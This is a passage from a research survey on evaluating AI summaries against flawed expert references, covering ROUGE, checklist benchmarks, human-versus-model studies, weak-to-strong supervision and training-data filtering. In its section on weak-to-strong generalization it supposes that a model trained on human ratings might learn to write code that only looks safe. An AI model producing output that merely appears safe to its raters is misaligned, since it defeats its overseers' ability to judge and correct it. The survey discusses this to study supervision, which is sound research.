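A reference summary is harder to correct than a wrong answer in a benchmark's answer key, because a document has many good summaries, and two of them may share few words and cover different facts. A score based on one expert's summary therefore reflects both how good the model's summary is and how closely it follows that expert's choices, including any omissions and unsupported additions.

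### How a faithful summary can score lower

ROUGE-1, the version of ROUGE that counts single words, is usually calculated as twice the number of words two summaries share, divided by the total number of words in both. Suppose an editor summarizes the stairway case as "In the first such ruling in the state, a landlord who ignores written notice may be liable." The editor added the first eight of this reference's 17 words from other work, and the opinion does not support them. The table shows the scores for four summaries that a model might write.

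| Model's summary | Words | Shared with reference | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A landlord who ignores written notice may be liable. | 9 | 9 | 0.69 |
| A landlord who ignores written notice for thirty days may be liable. | 12 | 9 | 0.62 |
| In the first such ruling in the state, a landlord is liable. | 12 | 11 | 0.76 |
| In the second such ruling in the state, a landlord who ignores written notice may be liable. | 17 | 16 | 0.94 |

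The two faithful summaries get the lowest scores. The more precise one scores worst because it includes the thirty days, which the editor left out. The third summary scores higher than both, even though it repeats the editor's addition, drops the condition about notice and changes "may be" to "is". The last summary is false, but changing "first" to "second" lowers its score by only one word in 17.

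Wan and Bansal (2022), in *FACTPEGASUS*, also point out that on XSum, a model that avoids a hallucination in the reference scores lower on ROUGE than one that repeats it. Cao and colleagues found that noisier training summaries raised ROUGE on the same dataset. Wan and Bansal still reported ROUGE for their summarizer, but they added two measures that compare each summary with the article.

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues examined whether ROUGE ranks models as people do. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 if they disagree on every pair. On articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, where annotators judged the references faithful 84% of the time, tau between ROUGE and the annotators' ratings of the models for faithfulness was 0.54. On XSum, where annotators judged the references faithful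 only 37% of the time, tau was −0.27, so ROUGE put nearly two thirds of the pairs in the opposite order from the annotators.

ROUGE tracked coherence much better on XSum (tau of 0.71), probably because the BBC's introductions are well written. ROUGE seems to reward whatever qualities the references have. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) notes that people much preferred summaries by prompted models such as GPT-3 to those by earlier fine-tuned models, although the fine-tuned models had higher ROUGE scores. ROUGE's dependence on the references may also explain this mismatch.

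### Checklists that copy the expert's omissions

Newer tests often compare meaning instead of words, which solves the problem of different wording but not of omissions. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,050 examples of professional writing tasks, such as summarizing a lawsuit from all its documents. Each task has a checklist that experts designed or validated. The lawsuit checklist has 26 items, including the remedy sought and the dates of all decrees.

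A language model, GPT-4o, extracts what the expert wrote about each item, or enters "N/A" if the expert wrote nothing about it. Another language model does the same for the text being tested. GPT-4o then compares the two entries for each item. Precision is the share of items where the expert's entry contains everything in the tested text's entry, and recall is the share where the tested text's entry contains everything in the expert's. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two. GPT-4o does not see the source documents during this comparison, and its instructions tell it not to worry about real-world facts.

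Suppose a checklist has ten items, the expert's summary covers eight of them, and a model covers all ten correctly. The expert's entry for the other two items is "N/A", which does not contain the model's answer, so precision falls to 80%. Applied literally, the rule also lowers recall to 80%, because the model's answer does not contain "N/A". F1 is then 80%, or 89% if GPT-4o passes those two items on recall anyway. A model that leaves out the same two items as the expert scores 100%. Within a single item, if the expert lists four decrees and the model correctly lists five, the model passes on recall but fails on precision.

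Ruan and colleagues tested 11 models, and the best, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an average F1 of only 26.8%. On lawsuits, it wrote something for 94% of the checklist items but had an F1 of 13.1%. The researchers take such gaps as a sign that models produce text that looks expert but is often wrong. That is probably true of many items, since these were 2025 models working from very long documents. But if the expert left an item blank, a correct entry gets the same mark as an invented one, so we can't tell from the score alone how many mismatches were the model's fault.

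Scoring a second expert's summary against the first's would help show whether the first is a good standard. *Not too long do read* (2025) made this kind of comparison for very short summaries of scientific papers, scoring people's summaries against another person's summary of the same paper. People's summaries scored higher than the models' on ROUGE and two similar measures. The pattern changed when the researchers used the papers' abstracts as references, so which summaries score higher can depend on whose summary is the standard.

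### Two studies from 2023

These penalties matter more if models now summarize better than the people who wrote the references, because a difference from the reference may then be an improvement. Two studies from 2023 suggested that models had already matched or surpassed those writers. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the results don't describe current models, but the dispute they started continues.

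Zhang and colleagues first had annotators rate the existing references for 100 articles from XSum and 100 from the CNN and *Daily Mail* collection. The XSum references averaged 3.0 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 4.3 for summaries by Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3, when its prompt contained no examples. Adding five of the references to the prompt lowered the model's faithfulness rating on XSum from 97% to 77%.

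Six freelance writers then summarized 50 articles from each collection in about 50 words, with three writers for each article. They had experience writing blog posts and product descriptions, and earned $4 per summary, which took about 12 to 15 minutes. They received the whole BBC article, including the opening sentence that XSum removes, so they had less need to add facts from memory. Annotators judged the new summaries faithful 93% of the time, compared with 64% for the old references and 98% for Instruct Davinci.

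Six people compared 100 pairs of summaries, one by a freelancer and one by the model, without knowing which was which. They preferred the two equally overall but hardly agreed on individual pairs (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07), and each had a fairly stable preference for one style or the other. One of them had also written summaries for the study and rarely copied from the articles, yet chose the model's more heavily copied summaries 57% of the time. An even split among people with such different tastes is weak evidence that the summaries were equally good.

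In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) collected 50 recent examples for each of five tasks and had two graduate students per task choose the better summary in each pair. The students preferred GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the human references on every task. Other annotators counted hallucinations in the references and in GPT-4's summaries. The table also shows how many of these hallucinations involved material from outside the source, calculated from the percentages in the paper.

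| Task | GPT-4, all hallucinations | GPT-4, outside material | Human, all hallucinations | Human, outside material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single news article | 8 | 4 | 13 | 8 |
| Several news articles | 5 | 2 | 62 | 45 |
| News in another language | 16 | 6 | 15 | 5 |
| Dialogue | 5 | 2 | 15 | 8 |
| Computer code | 9 | 3 | 46 | 41 |

Pu and colleagues concluded that most conventional summarization research was no longer necessary, though they called their title, "Summarization is (Almost) Dead," provocative. The human-written summaries contained 151 hallucinations and GPT-4's contained 43. Additions from outside the source, which annotators counted whether or not they were true, account for 90 of the 108 hallucinations separating the two. Misstatements of the source differed much less, with 44 in the human summaries and 26 in GPT-4's. Most of the apparent difference in accuracy therefore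 depends on whether a true addition counts as an error.

### The opposite result in 2026

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, June 2026) reached the opposite conclusion with much newer models. It compared human references with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The sources were Chinese web novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles, recorded conference talks, and EU laws in 24 languages.

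For each of 1,820 documents, three annotators rated six unlabelled summaries, one by a human and five by models, from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and then ranked them. The human summaries won 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. They led by 0.17 to 0.51 points on informativeness and faithfulness but trailed GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.13 to 0.25 points on coherence. When the five models served as judges, the human summaries won even more often, in 70% to 95% of comparisons, excluding each model's verdicts on its own work.

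The researchers also had the five models summarize their own unpublished paper, and each model made at least one mistake. Claude wrote that the paper used eight linguistic measures, when it used seven, and named the wrong statistic for agreement between annotators.

Liu and colleagues used the models between March and May 2026 and gave them little more than a prompt. Stronger models have appeared since, so the human lead may have shrunk or disappeared.

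### Why the studies disagree

The EU's reference summaries do better in a comparison partly because they were written as summaries. The EU publishes these official summaries so that people can understand its laws without reading the full text, whereas a BBC introduction was never meant to summarize the rest of its article.

But better references can't fully explain the disagreement, because both sides also commissioned new ones. The 2023 freelancers tied with the model, but when Liu and colleagues had 81 crowd workers write 120 new summaries, the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew by 0.03 to 0.09 points on every dataset. The researchers suggest that the models may have seen the original references in training, which would have helped the models in the main test. Another likely reason is that the new writers had up to two hours per document and followed the same detailed instructions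 as the models. With only 24 new summaries per dataset, the increase could also be partly due to chance.

The documents were also longer and harder than ordinary news. In the model judges' scores, human summaries of scientific papers led on informativeness by 0.18 points for the shortest third of papers and 0.54 for the longest third. A person who summarizes a short news article in 50 words has much less room to do better than a model.

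Liu and colleagues put more weight on how annotators gave their opinions. They argue that fluent writing can hide missing content when annotators give a single overall preference, and that separate ratings reveal it. This is plausible, but their data only partly support it, because the human summaries also won the overall rankings. Rating the four qualities first may have made annotators think more about content. In the 2023 study, however, Zhang and colleagues separately asked which summary contained more facts, and the freelancers won only 51.1% of the time.

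The choice of annotators may matter as much as the questions. Liu and colleagues accepted only the 167 of 787 candidates whose ratings resembled an expert's, and later excluded anyone who disagreed too much with the other annotators. This probably removed careless people, but it could also have removed people with consistent, unusual tastes, like some of those in the 2023 study. The higher agreement is therefore partly a result of the selection.

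The studies also differ in how they treat true facts that are not in the source. Pu and colleagues counted them as hallucinations. Liu and colleagues told annotators to check claims against the source first, and then to accept general knowledge that credible references confirm. Their definition of faithfulness therefore includes some factuality.

This choice reverses the result on SciNews, a collection of scientific papers paired with news articles for general readers. Four automatic methods split each summary into separate claims and checked them. The table gives the average share of claims the methods accepted when they could use only the scientific paper.

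| Writer | Score on SciNews, checked against the paper alone |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.752 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.751 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.748 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.729 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.724 |
| Human writers | 0.689 |

On one of the five datasets, the human writers came last when the methods checked summaries against the paper alone, but first when the methods could also search the web. On the other four, the human writers came first either way. Liu and colleagues explain that science writers add correct background that the paper omits as assumed knowledge, and a check against the paper alone marks it as wrong.

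This is probably right for most of the additions, but a web search is a risky way to check science news. If a news story exaggerates a finding, the search may turn up the press release that the exaggeration came from, or another story based on it, and the method could count the claim as confirmed. GPT-5.4 also did the checking for all four methods, although this doesn't seem to have raised its own score enough to beat the human writers.

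Neither rule suits every purpose. A reader of science news benefits from a sentence that explains what a protein does, even if the paper doesn't explain it. But a doctor who relies on a discharge summary needs to know whether a drug dose came from the record.

Other recent studies favour the models. In *References Matter* (2025), three graduate students rated four model summaries and five human ones for each of 48 documents, and usually gave the models higher scores. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) checked references for both unsupported and missing facts, and found that those for meetings and media interviews omitted much of the key information. Healthcare references were more complete but did not consistently beat current models. Liu and colleagues did not test conversations, so the two 2026 results can both be right.

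### Ten headache specialists

Most of the human writers in these studies were not specialists in the subjects they summarized. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. Ten headache specialists, with an average of 21.9 years of medical experience, each answered one clinical question, such as what the treatment options are for cluster headache, in 200 to 300 words with citations. Three language models answered the same questions using a system that searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, and summarized the abstracts it found.

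Each specialist then reviewed the four answers to five of the other questions without knowing who had written them. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

| Writer | Correctness | Completeness | Conciseness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 9.14 | 8.86 | 9.52 | 8.14 |
| Claude Sonnet | 9.12 | 8.40 | 9.52 | 7.34 |
| GPT-4o | 8.16 | 8.26 | 8.76 | 6.60 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.56 | 7.86 | 8.48 | 6.12 |

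The specialists' answers were the first choice in 26 of 50 reviews, about twice the number expected by chance. They did not differ significantly from Sonnet's on any of the four scores. The abstract says the specialists scored highest on every measure, but they tied with Sonnet on conciseness. The study had only ten questions, and the gap in usefulness was close to significant (p = 0.057), so the two may still differ in quality.

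Reviewers correctly identified the specialist's answer 64% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, so some may have favoured an answer because they thought a colleague wrote it. But one reviewer who correctly identified the specialist's answer still thought GPT-4o's might be more useful because it gave dosing ranges.

The written comments are more informative than the scores. The specialist reviewers valued advice on how to approach a patient, a sense of which trials mattered, and warnings that it was too early to draw a conclusion. Some of this expert judgement had no citation. A checker that allows only claims that the cited papers support would mark it down, although the reviewers considered it a reason to read an expert.

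The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the models, which read only abstracts, while the specialists could draw on full papers and their own practice. The models wrote their answers in early 2025, and newer ones might do better. The result is good evidence that a specialist's summary was still worth having then, but a poor reason to mark a current model down for differing from such a summary.

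### References written by models

If model summaries are often as good as the expert-written references, developers could use them as references. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, used model-written references to compare 19 small models on 2,000 news articles. Writing one new reference per article by hand would have taken about 500 hours, at 15 minutes each.

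The researchers first checked the method on existing human ratings, including those from Zhang and colleagues. On XSum, the correlation (tau) between ROUGE scores and people's ratings of relevance rose from 0.26 with the original references to 0.71 with references by Qwen1.5-72B, an open model. On the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, where the original references were better, it rose only from 0.67 to 0.78.

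But the new references were worse for scoring coherence on XSum, where agreement with people's ratings fell from 0.68 to 0.50, perhaps because the BBC's introductions had been good examples of coherent writing. Xu and colleagues measured factual consistency without relying on the references, using a separate program that compared each summary with its article.

Their case for replacing human references relies partly on a mistake. They cite Pu and colleagues as showing that people prefer model summaries to those of freelance authors. But that study built its references using the methods of existing datasets. The freelancers were in the other 2023 study, where their summaries tied with the model's. Anyone who knows the earlier work only from this one-sentence summary would overestimate the strength of the evidence.

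A model-written reference also reflects the habits and omissions of the model that wrote it, which related models may share. Xu and colleagues recognized that models from the same family might score higher because they write similarly, so they averaged the scores from two sets of references, one written by Qwen and one by Llama 2. This reduces the advantage but does not remove it, because they also tested smaller Qwen and Llama models. A small model from another company could include equally good facts and still lose points because Qwen and Llama chose different ones.

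## Can a model become more accurate than the experts who taught it?

A model can become more accurate than the experts who taught it if their errors are random, but systematic errors are harder to avoid learning. Whether the model learns them depends on how predictable they are and on what it had learned before training on the experts' summaries.

The answer also matters for keeping AI systems under control. Developers steer language models largely by having people rate the models' answers, then training the models to give more answers like the highly rated ones. This works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Nobody could reliably judge whether the code is safe to run, so a model trained on people's judgements might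 learn to write code that only looks safe.

### A weak model teaches a strong one

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had no model that surpassed every human expert, so they used a small model in place of the human. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) calls such set-ups proxies for a problem that may be far off. Burns's team trained the small model, the supervisor, on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on the correct answers to show the best performance the student could be expected to reach.

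Their main measure is how much of the gap between the supervisor and this best case the student closes. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the best case is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has closed half of the gap, and one that only copies its supervisor has closed none of it.

The students came from the GPT-4 family, and nearly all of them beat their supervisors. How far they got depended on the task:

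| Task | Share of the gap recovered | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests, such as science questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were closer in size | Passing the labels through models of intermediate size |
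| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student on the conversations without the ratings |

The last result is the most worrying for oversight, because predicting people's preferences is how developers turn human ratings into rewards.

A model that fits its labels perfectly also reproduces their errors, and Burns and colleagues agree that with unlimited data the student would be no more accurate than its supervisor. Their students did better because they trained briefly on limited data and already had a better grasp of the tasks than their supervisors. Even so, the students began to copy their supervisors' errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the examples once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points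 of the accuracy gap on the language tests, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

The confidence method changes the target to a weighted average of the supervisor's probability and the student's own rounded answer. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student clearly favours "yes", the student's answer is rounded to 100%. With equal weights the target is 65%, so training now favours "yes". For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered on the language tests from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less, or did harm, when the two models were close in size. The method presumably also strengthens the student's mistakes, so it should work best when the student is usually right.

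### Human errors may be easier to copy

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human supervisors. This is because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and become very good at predicting what people will say. They get no comparable practice at predicting a small model's mistakes.

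The researchers tested how much this matters by constructing different kinds of errors. The student ended up hardly more accurate than the supervisor when it could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly, but much more accurate than its labels when they contained the same number of errors at random. The difference therefore came from how predictable the errors were.

Many of the errors experts make are probably predictable. For example, the models trained on individual consultants' labels reproduced how readily each consultant gave the most severe grade. A language model trained on thousands of headnotes may already reproduce the way editors write them, which would make it easy for the model to pick up a habit such as dropping "written" before "notice".

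The large models may also have seen similar questions, with answers, in their original training. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this concern by testing image models that had learned without labels. One of them, trained on labels from a supervisor model with 56.6% accuracy, reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels. The student improved on its supervisor without having seen the answers before. But the supervisor was again a model, so this result does not show whether human errors are easier to copy.

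### Which errors does the student inherit?

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact answer for a simple kind of model. For example, a model might learn to predict a doctor's scores of how ill patients are, using a linear formula based on age and blood pressure. If the doctor scores older patients too high, by an amount that grows steadily with age, the formula can express this error, so the model inherits it. The doctor may also score too high on Mondays and too low on Fridays. If the day is unrelated to age and blood pressure, the formula can't express this error, and it averages out with enough patients.

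Li and Cai measure errors by their average square. Let *I* be the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent and therefore inherits, and *F* the part it filters out. Let *A* be the error the student would make even with perfect labels, for example because illness also depends on a blood test that the formula omits. Then

$$\text{supervisor's error} = I + F, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + I$$

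The student avoids the supervisor's errors that it can't copy, but it also makes new errors where it can't express something the supervisor got right. It is therefore more accurate than its supervisor exactly when *F* is greater than *A*.

In one of Li and Cai's examples, *A* is 2 and two supervisors each teach a separate student. The supervisors' average error is 5 in both situations below, and only the direction of their errors differs.

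| Situation | Supervisor | Supervisor's error | Inherited | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student filters out the large error | First | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| | Second | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| | Average | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Student inherits the large error | First | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| | Second | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| | Average | 5 | 4 | 6 |

The students' average error is therefore 3 in one situation and 6 in the other, although the supervisors are equally accurate in both. In the first situation, the supervisor with four times the error is the better teacher, so a developer who hired the more accurate expert would get the worse model.

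A developer also can't always identify the better supervisor by collecting more unlabelled cases. Li and Cai construct two scenarios in which the correct answers differ but the cases, the supervisors' labels and the resulting students are identical. In one, the first supervisor's student has an error of 4.25 and the second's has 8.25. In the other, the numbers are reversed. The developer needs some correct answers to tell which scenario holds.

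A small number of correct labels may be enough to decide how much weight to give each supervisor. Using *n* labels for this adds an error roughly proportional to 1/*n*, which grows at most in proportion to the number of supervisors minus one, however complex the student is. Knowing exactly how the supervisors were taught can reduce the number of labels needed, but nobody knows this about human experts.

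Li and Cai's proofs cover squared error and students whose predictions depend linearly on their labels, such as a simple formula fitted on top of a frozen network. They don't cover ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model, and all of the experiments use artificial data. In one experiment, the rank correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value as teachers was 0.70 when their errors pointed equally in all directions, but 0.34 when the errors had a strong structure. Li and Cai leave open how often accuracy and value as a teacher diverge in practice.

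The formula also implies that a more powerful student should inherit more of its supervisor's errors, because a student flexible enough to represent everything would filter out none of them. This seems to contradict the GPT-4 experiments. The likely explanation is that a large language model could fit its supervisor's mistakes but, in a short fine-tuning run, more readily uses what it has already learned. That protection should weaken with longer training, or when the mistakes resemble patterns the model has already learned from people.

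### When should a model trust a label?

Several recent methods try to leave out the labels most likely to be wrong. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) trained the student to estimate how likely it is to answer a question correctly. If the estimate is high enough, the student learns from its own answer. Otherwise it learns from the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The table shows the percentage of the gap recovered when a model with 1.8 billion parameters supervised one with 14 billion.

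| Test | Supervisor's labels only | With the confidence method | Selective labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 44.8 | 59.4 | 70.8 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 17.6 | 32.9 | 40.7 |
| CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) | 21.2 | 20.9 | 44.6 |

The advantage over other methods was sometimes small, and on BoolQ another training loss reached 40.1%. With the weaker GPT-2 as supervisor, selective training recovered only 14.9% on BoolQ. The confidence method left the student less accurate (62.2%) than GPT-2 itself (64.9%).

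In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) instead trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activity whether its answer is correct. They trained this network on questions with known answers from a different test, then kept only the supervisor's labels that the network rated most likely to be correct. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on five multiple-choice tests.

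| | OLMo 2 13B, taught by a 1B model | Qwen3 14B, taught by a 0.6B model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| Student before training | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| Student, randomly chosen labels | 74.7 | 86.0 |
| Student, trusted labels | 80.9 | 87.1 |
| Student, equally many correct labels | 81.2 | 87.0 |

Training on trusted labels worked almost as well as training on correct ones. Across eight pairs of models, the two results were statistically indistinguishable in five, and the trusted labels did better in one. A likely reason is that the trusted labels contained few errors for the models to learn. On these tests, with the Qwen supervisor, about 98% of them were correct.

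Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the student's accuracy before training, while Burns and colleagues measure it from the supervisor's accuracy. For OLMo, randomly chosen labels recovered 12% of the gap by the first measure but would have recovered 83% by the second, because the student was already far more accurate than its supervisor before training. The first measure is stricter and better reflects what the labels contributed.

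This method can't be applied directly to a doctor or a headnote editor, who has no internal activity for a network to read. It also worked poorly when the kind of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, studied what happens when experts label unfamiliar cases, such as a radiologist reading scans from a different machine. They used a model trained on ordinary photographs as the supervisor, had it label photographs degraded in 19 ways, and trained a student model on those labels. For 11 of the 19 types of degradation, the student became less accurate than its supervisor.

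Jeon and colleagues' remedy uses several supervisors. The student first learns from examples on which they all agree, then adjusts how much weight to give each one as training continues. It usually ended up giving the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, without seeing any correct labels. This is consistent with Li and Cai's proof that no such method can always work. The method works when agreement is a good sign of correctness. If every supervisor makes the same mistake, the student will learn that mistake first and may then favour whoever repeats it most consistently. Jeon and colleagues' supervisors mostly differed only in their random starting points, while human experts often share textbooks and training, so it's hard to say which group would share more mistakes.

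Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, add a check on similar cases when labelling individual steps of reasoning about how switching off one gene affects another. A label counts as more reliable if several automatic labellers agree on it and also on the 20 most similar steps. Unanimous cases tend to be easy, so the researchers choose examples that represent reliable and doubtful labels more evenly, instead of simply keeping the most reliable ones. They can then exclude particular groups of labels from training.

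The tests of all four methods used models as supervisors, not human experts. Chan and colleagues used automatic labels because having biologists check every step would cost too much. The results are good evidence that a student model can avoid many of a weaker model's errors, but only indirect evidence that it can avoid those of doctors, editors or scientists.

### When the source itself is wrong

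A model that has learned to override mistaken labels may also override the document it is summarizing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, count this as a failure. They give the example of a student's essay that describes Confucius as an American philosopher of the Civil War period. A model summarizing the essay might instead describe him as a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. The summary would be factual but unfaithful, and a teacher who read only the summary would not know the student had made a mistake.

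To measure how often this happens, the researchers took 1,000 Wikipedia texts, replaced names and other details with similar but wrong ones, such as "Bohr" for "Einstein", and asked models to summarize the results. In one version of the test, GPT-4o replaced the false detail with the original in 5.35% of cases. The rate was 11.81% for details in the first quarter of a text, 2.35% in the middle half and 0.97% in the last quarter.

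These percentages probably understate how often the model corrects the details it mentions, because they also count details that its summary left out. This may also explain part of the difference by position, since a summary of a Wikipedia article is more likely to mention details that appear early in the article.

Larger models generally made more of these corrections. GPT-4o-mini's rate was about half of GPT-4o's, and Llama 3.2 1B's was about half of Llama 3.1 8B's. This makes sense because a model has to know the right answer before it can restore it. But these models are all old now, and newer ones may also follow their sources more carefully. Telling GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to use only the given text roughly halved their rates.

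A model should correct a summary's errors about an opinion, but it should preserve errors in the opinion itself. If a headnote says that the landlord notified the tenant and the opinion says the reverse, a model that follows the opinion is more accurate than the expert who wrote the headnote. But a summary of Justice Black's dissent should still report his mistaken account of *Santa Clara*. If the model silently corrected it, the summary would misrepresent what Black wrote, and a lawyer relying on it could not tell that he had made the mistake.

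## How can the errors be filtered, corrected or avoided?

### Removing bad references before training

The simplest remedy is to discard references that the source does not support. *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) filters out references containing named entities that are missing from the source. Models trained on the filtered data produced fewer names that were not in the source.

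Such a filter removes most of XSum. *CaPE* (Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) kept 50,270 of the 204,017 training pairs (24.6%). BART trained on those pairs scored 8 to 18% lower on three versions of ROUGE than BART trained on the full set. Summaries from the model trained on the filtered pairs contained 43% of the entities in the journalists' introductions, compared with 54% for the model trained on the full set.

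Some of that drop is the filter's intended effect, because a model scores higher on both measures when it matches the journalists' unsupported additions. The rest is probably a real loss of quality from training on a quarter of the examples, but these scores can't separate the two.

Guo, Clavel and colleagues (2022) tried a milder filter in *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency*. They scored every article-summary pair with three automatic checks and dropped the lowest quarter on each, which kept 58% of XSum. ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, fell only from 21.8 to 21.5, while a random sample of the same size gave 20.3. But they also filtered the test references before calculating ROUGE, so this drop isn't comparable with the one Choubey and colleagues found.

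The milder filter also leaves a lot of noise. Maynez and colleagues' annotators found hallucinations in about 77% of XSum introductions. If that rate holds for the training set, at most 23% of its pairs are free of hallucinations, and at least 60% of the pairs that passed this filter contain them. The model's summaries improved slightly on the same three checks used to select its training data, but no people rated them.

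Other filters use a model's judgement of the whole text. *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation* (2020) trained a classifier to decide whether a headline follows from its article, and removed the pairs that the classifier rejected. The classifier was right 83.9% of the time on headlines where at least four of five crowd workers agreed, so it was presumably less accurate where they were more divided. In *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (2025), GPT-4o-mini selected 4,000 examples of general instructions and responses. Llama 3.1 8B did about as well when trained on these as when trained on the full set, which was more than twice as large.

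Filters can also remove too many examples when the text is technical. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (Flores and Cohan, 2024) used medical abstracts from Cochrane, an organization that reviews research on treatments, paired with plain-language summaries by experts. Removing every pair with an unsupported entity left 245 of 3,568, probably partly because medical software mistakes ordinary words such as "disease" for entities. When such words were excluded, 68 of 100 summaries had an unsupported entity, which suggests that about a third of the pairs should have survived instead of 7%.

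Deleting only the offending sentences kept 3,479 pairs. The share of the model's summaries with an unsupported entity fell from 69% to 42%, compared with a fall to 37% when whole pairs were removed. Rewriting the references, as Adams and colleagues did with hospital summaries, also keeps most of the data, but the rewriting model can introduce new false statements.

### Skipping examples that the model finds hard

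A developer can also leave the data alone and let the training process decide what to ignore. Kang and Hashimoto call their version loss truncation. It works as follows:

1. Train on all the examples for a while. The losses mean little at first, and even a flawed headline can teach the model to write fluently.
2. Record the losses on the last 10,000 examples, and find the cut-off that separates the highest fraction, *c*, from the rest.
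3. Continue training, but set the loss to zero for any example above the cut-off, so that the model learns nothing from it. Update the cut-off every 10,000 examples.

The method assumes that unsupported references are harder to predict than supported ones. This was largely true of the 300 Gigaword headlines that Kang and Hashimoto read. More than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 required facts that were not in the text.

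They also prove a guarantee about how closely the model's headlines resemble people's. The measure is the total variation distance, *d*, which is 0 if nobody could tell the two apart and 1 if an ideal judge always could. If *D* is the KL divergence measured only on the examples that remain, then

$$d^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}D + 2c + c^2$$

The bound is informative when *c* is small. But in the Gigaword experiment *c* was 0.6, so the last two terms add up to 1.56, which is uninformative because *d*² can never exceed 1. The evidence for the method there is therefore entirely experimental. Only about 35% of the headlines need outside facts, so dropping 60% also discards many good ones.

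Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. Headlines from the truncated model averaged 3.79, compared with 3.63 for the human headlines and 3.51 for an ordinary model using its best search method. The truncated model had an advantage, though, because it generated many candidates for each article and chose from the 10% it scored as most probable. This selection made its headlines much less varied. Kang and Hashimoto acknowledge that truncation favours headlines that are easy to predict.

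### "The evidence is current to [date]"

Flores and Cohan tested on five datasets whether flawed references have higher losses, as loss truncation assumes, and found that they often do not. Before fine-tuning, references with unsupported entities had no higher losses than the others. After one pass through the data their losses were higher, but the two groups still overlapped too much for any cut-off to separate them. On XSum, the average loss was 0.049 for references with unsupported entities and 0.043 for the others. The model had already been trained on XSum before the experiment, which may have made the unsupported references there easier to predict.

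The Cochrane summaries show how an unsupported statement can have a low loss. Many contain the phrase "The evidence is current to [date]", although the abstract gives no date. The phrase is so common that a model soon learns to predict it. Only the date is hard to predict, and a few unpredictable words hardly affect the loss for a long summary. Headlines are much shorter, so one unsupported word such as "Thursday" affects the loss more.

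Models trained on these summaries copied the phrase about how current the evidence was and made up the dates. For a review of a treatment in pregnancy, BART wrote that the evidence was "up-to-date as of February 2019". Another system gave two dates in the same summary, May 2017 and March 2017.

Loss truncation kept a date out of the summary in that example, so it can still help when its assumption holds only weakly. It lowered the share of summaries with an unsupported entity from 69% to 43% on Cochrane, but only from 77% to 73% on XSum.

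Flores and Cohan then calculated the cut-off from the entities alone, where an invented date stands out more. This lowered the Cochrane figure to 21%, but ROUGE fell to 22, from 38 with ordinary truncation, and results on XSum hardly improved. After training on XSum, the unsupported entities had lower losses than the supported ones.

### Teaching the model what to avoid

A model can't learn what makes an example bad if the example is removed from its training data. *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2022) instead gives BART an extra option during training. Whenever the reference contains an entity, the model can put some of its probability on "reject" rather than on predicting the word. This reduces its loss on entities it can't predict, while a penalty stops it from rejecting everything. When the model later writes a summary, it can't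 use the reject option, but it lowers the scores of candidates in which "reject" has a high probability.

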